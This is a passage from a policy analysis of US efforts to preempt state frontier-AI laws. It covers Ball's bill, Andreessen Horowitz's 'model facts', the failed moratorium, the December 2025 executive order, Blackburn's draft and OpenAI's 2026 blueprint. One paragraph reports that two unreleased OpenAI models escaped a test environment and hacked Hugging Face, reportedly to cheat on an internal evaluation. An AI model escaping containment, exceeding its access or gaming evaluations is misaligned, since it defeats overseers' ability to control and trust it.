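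He still thought a pause was worthwhile because it would give Congress and the public time to decide what they wanted. He considered AI too new for detailed statutes, and states were legislating at a pace he thought unprecedented for such a young technology. Some of their laws would be sensible and others would not, but even if they never conflicted, their number and variety would distract developers and eventually limit what they could build.

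Bullock replies, in effect, that under a pause on state laws, nobody finds out which of those laws help and which are a nuisance. He compares AI to electricity and aviation, where the states and the federal government divided responsibility over decades as problems appeared. By the time Congress preempted state rules on airline rates, routes and services in 1978, both levels of government had regulated air travel for many years, and most state aviation laws stayed in place afterward. He also argues that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, so Congress could wait. But he accepts that an early regulatory mistake can be hard to undo, which is the best argument for Ball's position.

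Another objection is that Ball's bill would displace some state laws without replacing them. Bullock argues that Congress should displace state laws only to the extent that it adopts a policy of its own, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. Ball's bill sets a federal rule for disclosure, and its annex on children covers part of mental health. But it contains no federal rule on algorithmic pricing or discrimination by AI developers, so for three years only general laws would apply to them in those areas. One of Ball's readers asked why anyone would want to protect algorithmic pricing.

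Bullock also thought the mental health category was far too broad. He suspected that Ball was aiming at state laws on AI therapy, but the wording could also block many harmless or useful laws. He preferred a two-year pause, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. Even so, he concluded that Ball's proposal struck "approximately the correct balance" and identified the affected state laws better than any other public proposal.

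Critics who want stricter federal rules could object that Ball's bill fixes its spending and user thresholds in the statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should. The group, which advocates AI safeguards, therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which developers the law covers and what they must report. Ball's bill would let the FTC decide how to count users and when a modified model needs new evaluations, but not change the thresholds. If training a dangerous model became much cheaper, Congress would have to amend the law to cover its developer.

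### Andreessen Horowitz's five model facts

Andreessen Horowitz has a more direct financial interest in the outcome than Ball had in 2025, because it owns stakes in companies that AI laws could affect. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm first when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said in its recorded discussion *Who Regulates AI?* that the firm had supported the failed moratorium.

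a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* covers much more than frontier AI. It also deals with child safety, fraud, worker training, computing infrastructure, research funding and the government's own use of AI. On transparency, it suggests that Congress consider requiring the developers of base models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, to disclose five "AI model facts":

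1. Who built the model.
2. When it was released and what period its training data covers.
3. What it is for, and which kinds of input and output it supports.
4. Which languages it supports.
5. Its terms of service or licence.

None of these facts concern safety testing. A reader could learn which languages a model supports, but not whether its developer had tested its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires developers to disclose similar basic facts, but it also requires more. The roadmap would require only the basic facts and would exempt less powerful models altogether.

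Andreessen Horowitz had proposed the same idea in April 2025 in *AI Model Facts*, as an alternative to state and federal disclosure bills. *AI Model Facts* compares the list to a nutrition label, which gives shoppers the information they need to choose between products. By that standard, a long account of a developer's risk testing seems of little use, since few customers will read it.

The nutrition label is a reasonable model for consumer disclosure but a poor substitute for a safety framework, because a frontier transparency law is meant to inform more people than customers. Researchers and officials need to know how developers handle risks such as a pandemic caused with the help of an AI model, even if the information never influences a purchase. Such a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model and could not have protected themselves by choosing a different one.

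The roadmap treats severe risks separately, suggesting that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control. Government tests could be more credible than a company's own, but the roadmap does not specify whether developers would have to give the office access to their models or whether the office would publish the results. The roadmap also argues that AI adds no net new risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. That would follow only if both sides gained equally, and the same passage warns that AI could allow many more groups to attack critical infrastructure.

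The firm also argues that a disclosure rule may be unconstitutional, because courts limit the government's power to compel speech. The rule could fail if the required information is controversial or not purely factual, or if the burden is excessive. Requiring companies to disclose the five facts would be easy to defend on these grounds, but a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge because it requires a company to state a judgement about its own product.

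The list may have had some influence. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have a federal agency test a template for documenting AI models. The template's fields, as named in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, closely resemble the five facts.

### Rules on development and rules on use

Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap would give Congress the lead in regulating how companies develop models and leave states to police harmful uses within their borders. States could enforce their laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and courts could still hear injury claims. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* treated this as a notable break with exclusive national oversight. The article appeared a week after President Trump signed an executive order pressing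 states to drop their AI laws.

Safety frameworks and system cards cover how companies develop and test models, which the Andreessen Horowitz roadmap would probably leave to the federal government. If Congress enacted the roadmap as written and excluded states from that area, a disclosure of five facts about a model could replace much more demanding state disclosures. Ball's bill would at least replace them with a detailed safety framework, and its limits on the states would expire after three years, while the roadmap has no expiry date.

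Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, explained the reasoning in the firm's recorded discussion by comparing AI models to cars. He said California can set its own speed limits, but letting it redesign the engine of every car in the country would cause chaos. He had made the argument more carefully in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025). A pig farmer can raise some animals to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, but an AI company cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state. A state rule on training therefore changes the product everyone else receives.

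This is a serious objection to a state law that dictates how developers train their models, but it applies much less to disclosure. In Frazier's comparison, SB 53 requires the manufacturer to disclose its crash-test results, not to change the engine. Developers bear the cost of writing the documents, and publicity may push them to change their behaviour, but the law does not force them to build a different model for the rest of the country.

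### The cost to start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as an advocate for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its main practical argument is that disclosure rules hurt small companies most. A large company can hand the work to its legal department, while a start-up has to hire someone or take engineers away from the product. The start-up also faces penalties if it publishes something inaccurate. Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025) reported that the firm called these burdens "extraordinarily expensive". If these burdens kept start-ups out of the market, the largest developers would face less competition, and customers would have fewer and worse products.

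The roadmap does not estimate these costs. The argument is still plausible for laws that apply to companies of every size, and differences between states would add to the expense. In the firm's recorded discussion, Frazier counted about 1,100 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025, although he thought the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns. Bullock expected that most of the bills would never become law.

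The argument is much weaker against frontier transparency laws, which mostly spare small companies. If Andreessen Horowitz worries that legislators will lower the thresholds later, that is a reason to write them into the statute, as Ball did, rather than to remove safety testing from the disclosures.

### Other requests for a national standard

Several think tanks also asked Congress to limit state AI laws, but most proposed little on frontier transparency. Google, Microsoft and Meta do not seem to have published a comparable draft law in the same months.

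Frazier's September 2025 article included his own bill, the UNITE-AI Act. Like Ball's, it would limit the states for three years, but it would cover far more kinds of state action. States could not license developers, restrict the release of models or require safety tests unless they obtained a waiver under strict conditions. They would keep their authority over the use of AI. The bill's stated purposes do not include disclosure by developers, so the public would get less in return than under Ball's.

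The length of the pause had earlier support from the centre-left. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, Fung (2025) argued that ten years was too long for a moratorium and that it did not belong in a budget bill. He preferred a three-year pause passed through the normal legislative process.

Free-market groups focused on the burden of inconsistent state laws. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute reminded Congress that it had already preempted state rules in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety. He also cited Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's. Thierer's precedents support his case less than they appear to. Bullock notes that the broad preemption of state medical device rules comes with an elaborate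 system of federal regulation, and that supporters of AI preemption would presumably oppose such a system for AI.

A year after the moratorium was removed from the budget bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called the removal a mistake in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026). But the group opposed a reported plan to trade preemption for new laws on children's online safety and digital replicas, because it feared that combining the issues would sabotage the debate on each.

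Bullock's suggestions came closer to a frontier transparency law. He listed mandatory disclosure by frontier developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures Congress might consider, and thought none would significantly burden innovation. He suggested that if Congress passed the disclosure and whistleblower rules, it could displace only the state laws on those two subjects. States could still regulate everything else, including pricing and discrimination, which Ball's bill would bar them from regulating for three years.

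## Congress and the White House, from the failed moratorium to spring 2026

While companies and think tanks published these proposals, Republican leaders in Washington mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI, at first without offering federal rules in return. By the end of March 2026, members of Congress had produced two texts that would require some disclosure from developers, but neither combined public disclosure of severe risks with a clear rule on state frontier laws.

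### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium in the House's 2025 budget bill would have barred states and local governments for ten years from passing or enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, apart from some criminal laws. It would still have allowed laws that "facilitate" AI. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Alvarez (2025) argued that nobody could apply this distinction consistently. For example, a state law that gives faster building permits to developers that publish a safety framework helps the companies that accept the offer, but it also regulates them. Alvarez added that the bill's definitions could cover virtually any computational tool and that private companies could have sued states to enforce the ban.

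Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced nearly the same text in the Senate, but without the exception for criminal laws. His version could have blocked a Utah law against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to the grant programme, but Alvarez thought the wording probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk for states that kept their AI laws.

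Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. She soon turned against it, arguing that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The opposition was narrower than the margin suggests. Alvarez blamed the defeat on poor drafting and on the awkward changes needed to fit the ban into a budget bill, and Cruz promised to try again.

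According to Alvarez, large AI companies and their trade groups had lobbied for the moratorium, so industry influenced the attempt to limit the states. But the moratorium did not require any disclosure, and Anthropic had not yet published its July outline when the Senate voted. If the moratorium had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53 until about 2035, and no federal disclosure rule would have replaced it.

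### The defence bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump supported the idea on social media, arguing that state overregulation threatened AI investment. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so members often try to attach provisions that would struggle to pass on their own. Unlike a budget bill, however, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which Republicans could not reach without Democrats.

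The Center for American Progress opposed the plan within days in a report by Alvarez, which urged Congress to set a federal floor and let states go further. Some Republicans also objected to limiting the states without a federal law. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) lists Blackburn among the critics of such suggestions from Cruz and others. The attempt failed, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reports.

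Anthropic and Dean Ball had published their disclosure texts by then, but there is no sign that House leaders planned to use either. Ball worked at the Foundation for American Innovation when he published his bill. In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the foundation wrote that the moratorium debate had produced a "deviously simple consensus" that Congress should not displace state AI laws without a national framework. People still disagreed about what the framework should contain.

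### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he directed federal agencies to challenge state laws and his advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. The order did not cancel any state laws, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their broadband money. Cruz had tried similar financial pressure in the summer.

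Two provisions of the order bear directly on frontier transparency. First, Commerce had to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers to disclose information. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it makes developers publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, although the only state law the order describes is Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. Second, after Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to begin considering a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws.

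The second provision could have led to a federal frontier transparency rule without a new statute. But the order does not specify what developers would have to disclose, or which existing statute would let a communications regulator require it. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so, so any rule would have faced an immediate court challenge.

Trump also told his special adviser for AI and crypto and his science adviser to recommend a federal law that would displace conflicting state AI laws. Their proposal could not displace otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Catastrophic risk was not on this list, though the advisers could add other subjects.

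The order cites no company or think tank. Ball may have had some indirect influence as the primary author of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. That plan had already made similar recommendations on preemption, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). But Ball wrote it as a White House official, and the order contains neither of the disclosure duties he later proposed. The order's First Amendment provision resembles an argument in Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, which the firm published six days after the order. The firm may have made the same argument to officials earlier, but the resemblance does not show that it did.

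### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House published the recommendation on March 20, 2026, as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It is a few pages of bullet points on children, electricity costs, copyright, free speech, innovation, jobs and state law. The administration wanted Congress to turn it into legislation by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

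The White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could keep their zoning powers, their rules on their own use of AI, and laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But they could not do three things:

- regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and important for foreign policy and national security;
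- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it;
- penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

The restriction on regulating development is the main threat to the state frontier laws. If Congress enacted it as written, the hypothetical Harbor AI would argue that SB 53 regulates how it develops models. If Harbor won, it could stop publishing its safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents to California, and no comparable federal requirements would apply. California could answer that SB 53 only makes Harbor describe its own practices. The phrase "undue burdens" would not settle the dispute because, as Just Security points out, it has no established meaning in federal preemption law.

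The Foundation for American Innovation noticed the same gap. It thought the framework was a good basis for negotiation, but observed that the White House had proposed no transparency or safety-testing requirements for frontier developers and no whistleblower protections. It noted that such rules were common in state laws and advised Congress to set national disclosure duties "sooner rather than later". This criticism carries some weight because the think tank supports preemption and liked most of the document.

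The White House came closest to addressing frontier risk when it recommended that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. This would give officials more expertise but would not require developers to disclose anything to them. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI.

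The framework neither cites nor adopts any company's transparency text. Common Dreams quoted Yvette Clarke, a Democratic representative, calling it "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", but she did not identify a source document. The best argument for industry influence is that the framework divides authority between Congress and the states much as the Andreessen Horowitz roadmap does. But Kevin Frazier had defended a similar division, so the White House could have taken the idea from elsewhere. If the White House did borrow from the roadmap, it left out even the five basic facts that the firm would have developers disclose.

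### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Six days later, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The bill would give the FTC a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The rules would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them.

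A company would be covered if it offered a model that met any of four tests: strong performance on tasks that could seriously threaten security, public health, civil rights or similar interests; more than 10 million monthly users; more than 10 million monthly downloads; or more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The last figure matches the threshold in the state frontier laws, but the user test would also cover popular models that cost much less to train. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The FTC could update the numerical thresholds, whereas Ball's bill would leave that to Congress.

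Companies would have to summarise where their training data came from, whether they collect data from users, and how much computing power they used to build their models. They would also have to disclose each model's purpose, known limitations, release date, knowledge cutoff and languages, and how they monitor and respond to incidents. They would report results on public or industry-standard benchmarks and describe the model's precautions on twelve sensitive subjects, including biological weapons, cybersecurity, elections, hiring and housing.

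The bill would require more than a product description, but it would not require a safety framework. A developer would not have to set danger thresholds, promise safeguards or report critical safety incidents to the government. Harbor AI could probably comply by publishing its score on a public benchmark instead of running its specialists' test for biological weapons. The sponsors were more concerned with consumers and artists than with catastrophes. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), gives loan decisions, housing and health advice as examples of where a flawed model could do harm.

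The bill is stricter than the state laws on redactions. Companies could withhold material to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but the redaction clause does not mention trade secrets. This is surprising, since Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he did not want companies to give away their "secret sauce". The FTC might protect trade secrets by asking for less detail.

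H.R. 8094 has no clause on state law. Developers could comply with both the FTC's rules and the state frontier laws, so states could probably keep enforcing theirs, with the federal rules as a minimum. The bill would therefore not give companies the single national rule they wanted unless Congress added a preemption clause.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) provides the best evidence of industry involvement. In it, Beyer said he had "lots of conversations" with foundation model developers and had tried to minimise their objections. His account shows that he consulted developers, but not that he used any company's draft. He had introduced a bill with the same name in December 2023, according to Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer, Eshoo Introduce Landmark AI Regulation Bill* (2023), well before Anthropic, Ball or Andreessen Horowitz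 published the proposals described above.

The 2026 version of the bill overlaps with all three proposals. Companies could comply by putting the information in a system card, which Anthropic also wanted developers to publish. Like Ball's proposal, the bill mentions model specifications, and several of the basic facts it covers are also on Andreessen Horowitz's list. But developers were already publishing documents of this kind, and the sponsors did not credit any of the proposals.

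The sponsors named Americans for Responsible Innovation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America as endorsers, but no AI company. TechNet, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government that its members supported federal transparency rules in general. Neil Chilson thought companies might distrust rules written by the FTC, which critics were accusing of politicisation. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation objected that the bill seemed designed to create more lawsuits against AI companies. His objection is reasonable for training data, since a public summary of sources could help copyright owners decide whom to sue, but benchmark results for weapons and cyberattacks carry much less of that risk.

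As of August 2026, LegiScan's page for the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn came closer to a frontier transparency law in December 2025 with an outline of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her draft of nearly 300 pages, released on March 18, 2026, left out the outline's most relevant section. The two official summaries, both titled *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, show the change.

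| | December 2025 outline | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for managing catastrophic risk | Required of large frontier developers | Not listed |
| Public transparency reports on frontier models | Required | Not listed |
| Reports to the Department of Homeland Security | Regular reports, plus a channel for developers and employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously | Not listed |
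| Evaluation by the Department of Energy before deployment | Required | Required |
| State laws on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | Displaced | No equivalent clause listed |

The outline credits no source for the missing section. The section's vocabulary and structure are close to those of SB 53, which also combines duties for "large frontier developers" with transparency reports and a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic's July text had no incident reporting and no preemption clause, so California's law is the likelier model. If so, Blackburn's proposal would have applied California's approach nationwide while stopping California from enforcing its own version. Her press release for the March 2026 draft did not explain why the section was missing.

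Only disclosure to the government remained. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, which would study risks such as loss of control and adversaries using the systems as weapons. They could not deploy a system until they had met the programme's requirements. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation explained that the department could demand a developer's code, training data, model weights and architecture details.

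This would give officials far more than SB 53 does, but tell the public less about how developers handle severe risks. If Harbor AI skipped its test for biological weapons, the department might find out before release and keep the model off the market, but Harbor's customers might never hear about it.

The Foundation for American Innovation objected that the programme would duplicate the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and would turn voluntary testing into something like drug approval. It also warned that foreign hackers would try to steal model weights from the Energy Department, which had suffered 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. The security objection is strong, but it applies mainly to storing the weights, and evaluators can run many tests while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

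Blackburn presented the draft as a way to establish "one federal rulebook" and put Trump's executive order into law, but it would preempt far less state law than that suggests. Under its last title, the act would not preempt any generally applicable law, and some other titles have their own preemption clauses. The title on children's online safety, for example, would displace conflicting state laws but let states protect minors more strictly, according to Latham & Watkins. In *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Barnes & Thornburg warned clients that many state transparency and audit laws might survive.

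SB 53 singles out AI developers, so the exception for generally applicable laws might not protect it. But it might not need the exception, since no section heading under the evaluation title mentions preemption. Developers could publish their frameworks in California and also submit to federal evaluation, so a court would probably uphold both requirements unless it found that Congress wanted the federal programme to be exclusive.

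Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reported that Blackburn had worked with the White House on the draft. The two texts were nevertheless hard to reconcile. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, but two days earlier Blackburn had proposed requiring developers to pass a federal evaluation before deployment. Neither her summaries nor her press release cites a transparency text from a company or think tank. The supporters she later quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* included the Authors Guild and the Article III Project, whose founder praised the bill for ending the "50-state patchwork".

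## OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint dated June 2, proposed a way to fill the gap that the Congressional texts of spring 2026 had left between disclosure and preemption. It appeared in the same week as a White House executive order on AI security and a House discussion draft. OpenAI wanted Congress to base a national framework on the state frontier laws, replace those laws with it, and have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. OpenAI also wanted preparations across government, such as stronger export controls and investment in defences against biological attacks.

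The blueprint is a policy paper, not a draft bill. It contains no legal definitions, company thresholds or penalty amounts. OpenAI expected policymakers, industry and technical experts to settle the details of CAISI's role later.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI uses "reverse federalism" to mean that states agree on common rules first and Congress then adopts them nationally. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium instead wanted states to hold off while the federal government decided what to do. OpenAI says California, New York and Illinois have already taken the first step, and that their laws show a consensus exists.

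Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported in May that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, had turned to the states as a fallback because Congress was deadlocked. He wanted a "critical mass" of them to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept.

There is consensus on disclosure but much less agreement on audits. Only Illinois requires one, under SB 315, which the governor had not yet signed when OpenAI published the blueprint. OpenAI still included a yearly audit in its national framework, so Congress would be adopting the strictest state's rule on audits if it followed the proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, told Politico that OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits had pleasantly surprised him.

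### The seven elements

OpenAI lists seven things that a national framework should include "at a minimum":

1. Companies evaluate their models for severe risks, apply appropriate safeguards, and explain why the remaining risks are under control.
2. They publish safety frameworks and transparency reports.
3. Large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year.
4. Companies report critical safety incidents involving deployed models.
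5. They protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
6. Employees who report serious concerns have protection from retaliation.
7. Companies that break the rules face enforceable consequences, and the law gives them no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms.

The evaluations would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; misalignment; and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The last of these is the main addition to the state laws' list of dangers. OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems and thought it might become the most consequential frontier safety issue of the next decade.

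The reporting duty covers only incidents involving deployed models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI had not released either model to the public, so a law that followed the blueprint's wording might not have required the company to report the attack.

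### Frameworks, reports and the annual audit

Under the blueprint, developers would publish how they evaluate severe risks, apply safeguards, decide whether to deploy a model and track progress towards recursive self-improvement. Apart from the last item, this is close to what SB 53 already requires. OpenAI does not specify how often companies would report, or to which agency.

The blueprint would let companies redact material to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information". The state laws do not list proprietary information as a ground for redaction, and unlike the blueprint they require developers to justify whatever they withhold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision markup for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, is the fullest critique of the plan. It calls the blueprint's redaction categories "broad enough to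 absorb almost anything" and suggests that developers file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. Filing it would add little work, since developers covered by the state laws have to keep the unredacted version anyway.

The yearly audit is easy to confuse with two other outside checks in the blueprint.

| | Annual audit | CAISI evaluation | Technical assessment |
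|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A third party that the developer hires | CAISI | An organisation that CAISI has certified |
| When | Every year | Before the release of one of the most capable models | Periodically |
| What it examines | Compliance with the safety framework and other duties, internal controls, governance | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the risk that remains | Progress towards recursive self-improvement, internal use of powerful models, security, monitoring |
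| Who receives the findings | Not specified | The public, through the developer | CAISI |

The auditor would check whether the company did what it promised, not whether the model is safe. An auditor with access to company records should notice that Harbor AI, the hypothetical developer, skipped the test for biological weapons it had promised, though perhaps not until months after the release. Harbor would pass the audit if it promised a weak test and ran it.

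Khan also raised the common concern that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. She proposed rotating auditors or having someone else select them. Congress could partly address this by copying the Illinois act's rules on auditor independence. A shortage of auditors would be harder to fix. Khan thought hardly anyone was qualified to audit a frontier developer. With only about five such companies, she thought government staff could do the work sooner and more independently. But relying on government staff would make every check depend on the same agency's budget, whereas OpenAI wanted several sources of expertise.

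### Evaluation before release

CAISI already tests some models by voluntary agreement. OpenAI would make testing mandatory, but only after Congress had built up the agency with permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring, and access to classified computers and to experts from the national security agencies. "Once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. OpenAI does not specify who would decide that CAISI was ready.

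CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would also set a deadline for CAISI, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

Suppose the rule is in force with a 45-day deadline, and Harbor submits a new model. CAISI finishes its evaluation on day 40. It finds that the model at first refuses to help with a biological weapon but helps when a user rephrases the question, and it recommends a stronger filter. Harbor can add the filter or release the model without it, but either way it has to publish the finding and its response. Ignoring the recommendation would not break the evaluation rule, but Harbor would have a separate duty to apply appropriate safeguards, and the finding would be good evidence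 of a breach. A regulator could use that evidence to seek a penalty after the release, but not to block the release.

Harbor submits its next model while CAISI is busy with two rival models. On day 45, with the biological tests half finished, Harbor releases the model. It has no completed findings to publish, so the public sees only Harbor's own transparency report. The blueprint doesn't specify whether CAISI would finish the tests afterwards or whether Harbor would have to disclose that they were incomplete. It also excuses delays caused by "other constraints" and does not exclude delays caused by the developer. Harbor might therefore benefit from being slow to give CAISI access, unless Congress started counting the days only when CAISI had everything it needed.

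Harbor could still lose some government business if it missed the evaluation, because OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Harbor might have to wait for CAISI, or find another recognised evaluator, before selling the model to those agencies.

The argument for a deadline is that without one, an agency could hold up a release indefinitely, which would in effect turn the evaluation into a licence. Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI a month later, thought the proposal reasonable partly because a civilian agency would do most of the testing without classifying it. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Ball's comment and agreed that a time limit made the evaluation hard to object to. He expected national security officials to step in if a result were alarming enough, whatever the statute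 allowed. But that safeguard works only if CAISI has finished the relevant tests.

Khan objected that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. OpenAI's phased approach helps at first, because the duty would not begin until CAISI could handle it, but it doesn't address a later budget cut or a year with twice as many releases. Khan suggested extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of letting the developer go ahead automatically. This seems better than OpenAI's rule, since the developer would lose some time but would still know when the wait would end. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed going much further by letting the government block releases that failed its tests.

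### The preemption sentence

With the federal framework in place, OpenAI wants Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate in other areas, including youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education.

Under this sentence, the federal law would displace state laws that address the same risks, even if it had no matching requirement. Suppose New York made developers test for biological weapons risks before using a model internally, and the federal law required such tests only before public release. New York could keep its test if Congress displaced only the state rules that duplicated federal ones. Under OpenAI's wording, New York would probably lose it, because the federal law would already address biological weapons. The seven elements are the minimum for Congress to enact, but states could not add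 to the resulting law's requirements on the risks it covers. This restriction would have no expiry date, whereas Ball's would last three years.

The phrase "seek to regulate" suggests that a general law against fraud would survive, since its purpose is unrelated to frontier AI. Injury claims are less certain to survive. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, which implies that people could still sue, but it does not propose a savings clause for claims under state law. Khan expected years of litigation over the line between frontier safety and ordinary consumer protection unless Congress defined the phrase precisely.

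Mowshowitz thought the blueprint was far better than he had expected and was willing to consider the bargain. He would accept a ban on state rules that duplicated the federal audits, frameworks and reports. He was much more reluctant to give up all state authority over frontier risks, because Congress might never act again. He also considered the state laws weak, expected negotiations in Congress to weaken them further, and doubted that million-dollar fines would change how the largest developers behave.

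### OpenAI's requests in 2025

OpenAI had also sought relief from state law the year before, but offered much less in return. In March 2025, it sent the White House science office its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, the first of which was preemption (Lehane, 2025). Companies would cooperate with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and give the government information about risks and new capabilities. Participants would receive protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example of such rules. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

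In August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI took a different approach. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This was not preemption, because California itself would have chosen to defer. OpenAI was well placed to qualify immediately, since it had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI. Because either step would have been enough, a company could have chosen a CAISI agreement that involved no public disclosure.

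In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It also asked California to exempt smaller developers, which could not absorb compliance costs as easily as large ones. California exempted most of them from SB 53's main duties but agreed to defer to federal rules only on incident reporting.

OpenAI wanted one set of rules for frontier models in both 2025 and 2026, but its offer in exchange changed from voluntary cooperation to mandatory disclosure, audits and federal testing. This substantial change makes the blueprint more than a repackaged request for preemption. OpenAI's political interests changed less. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) noted that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that campaigns for a national framework overriding state rules.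 She saw OpenAI's state and federal efforts as consistently aiming to influence who writes the rules.

### Lehane's July essay and its aftermath

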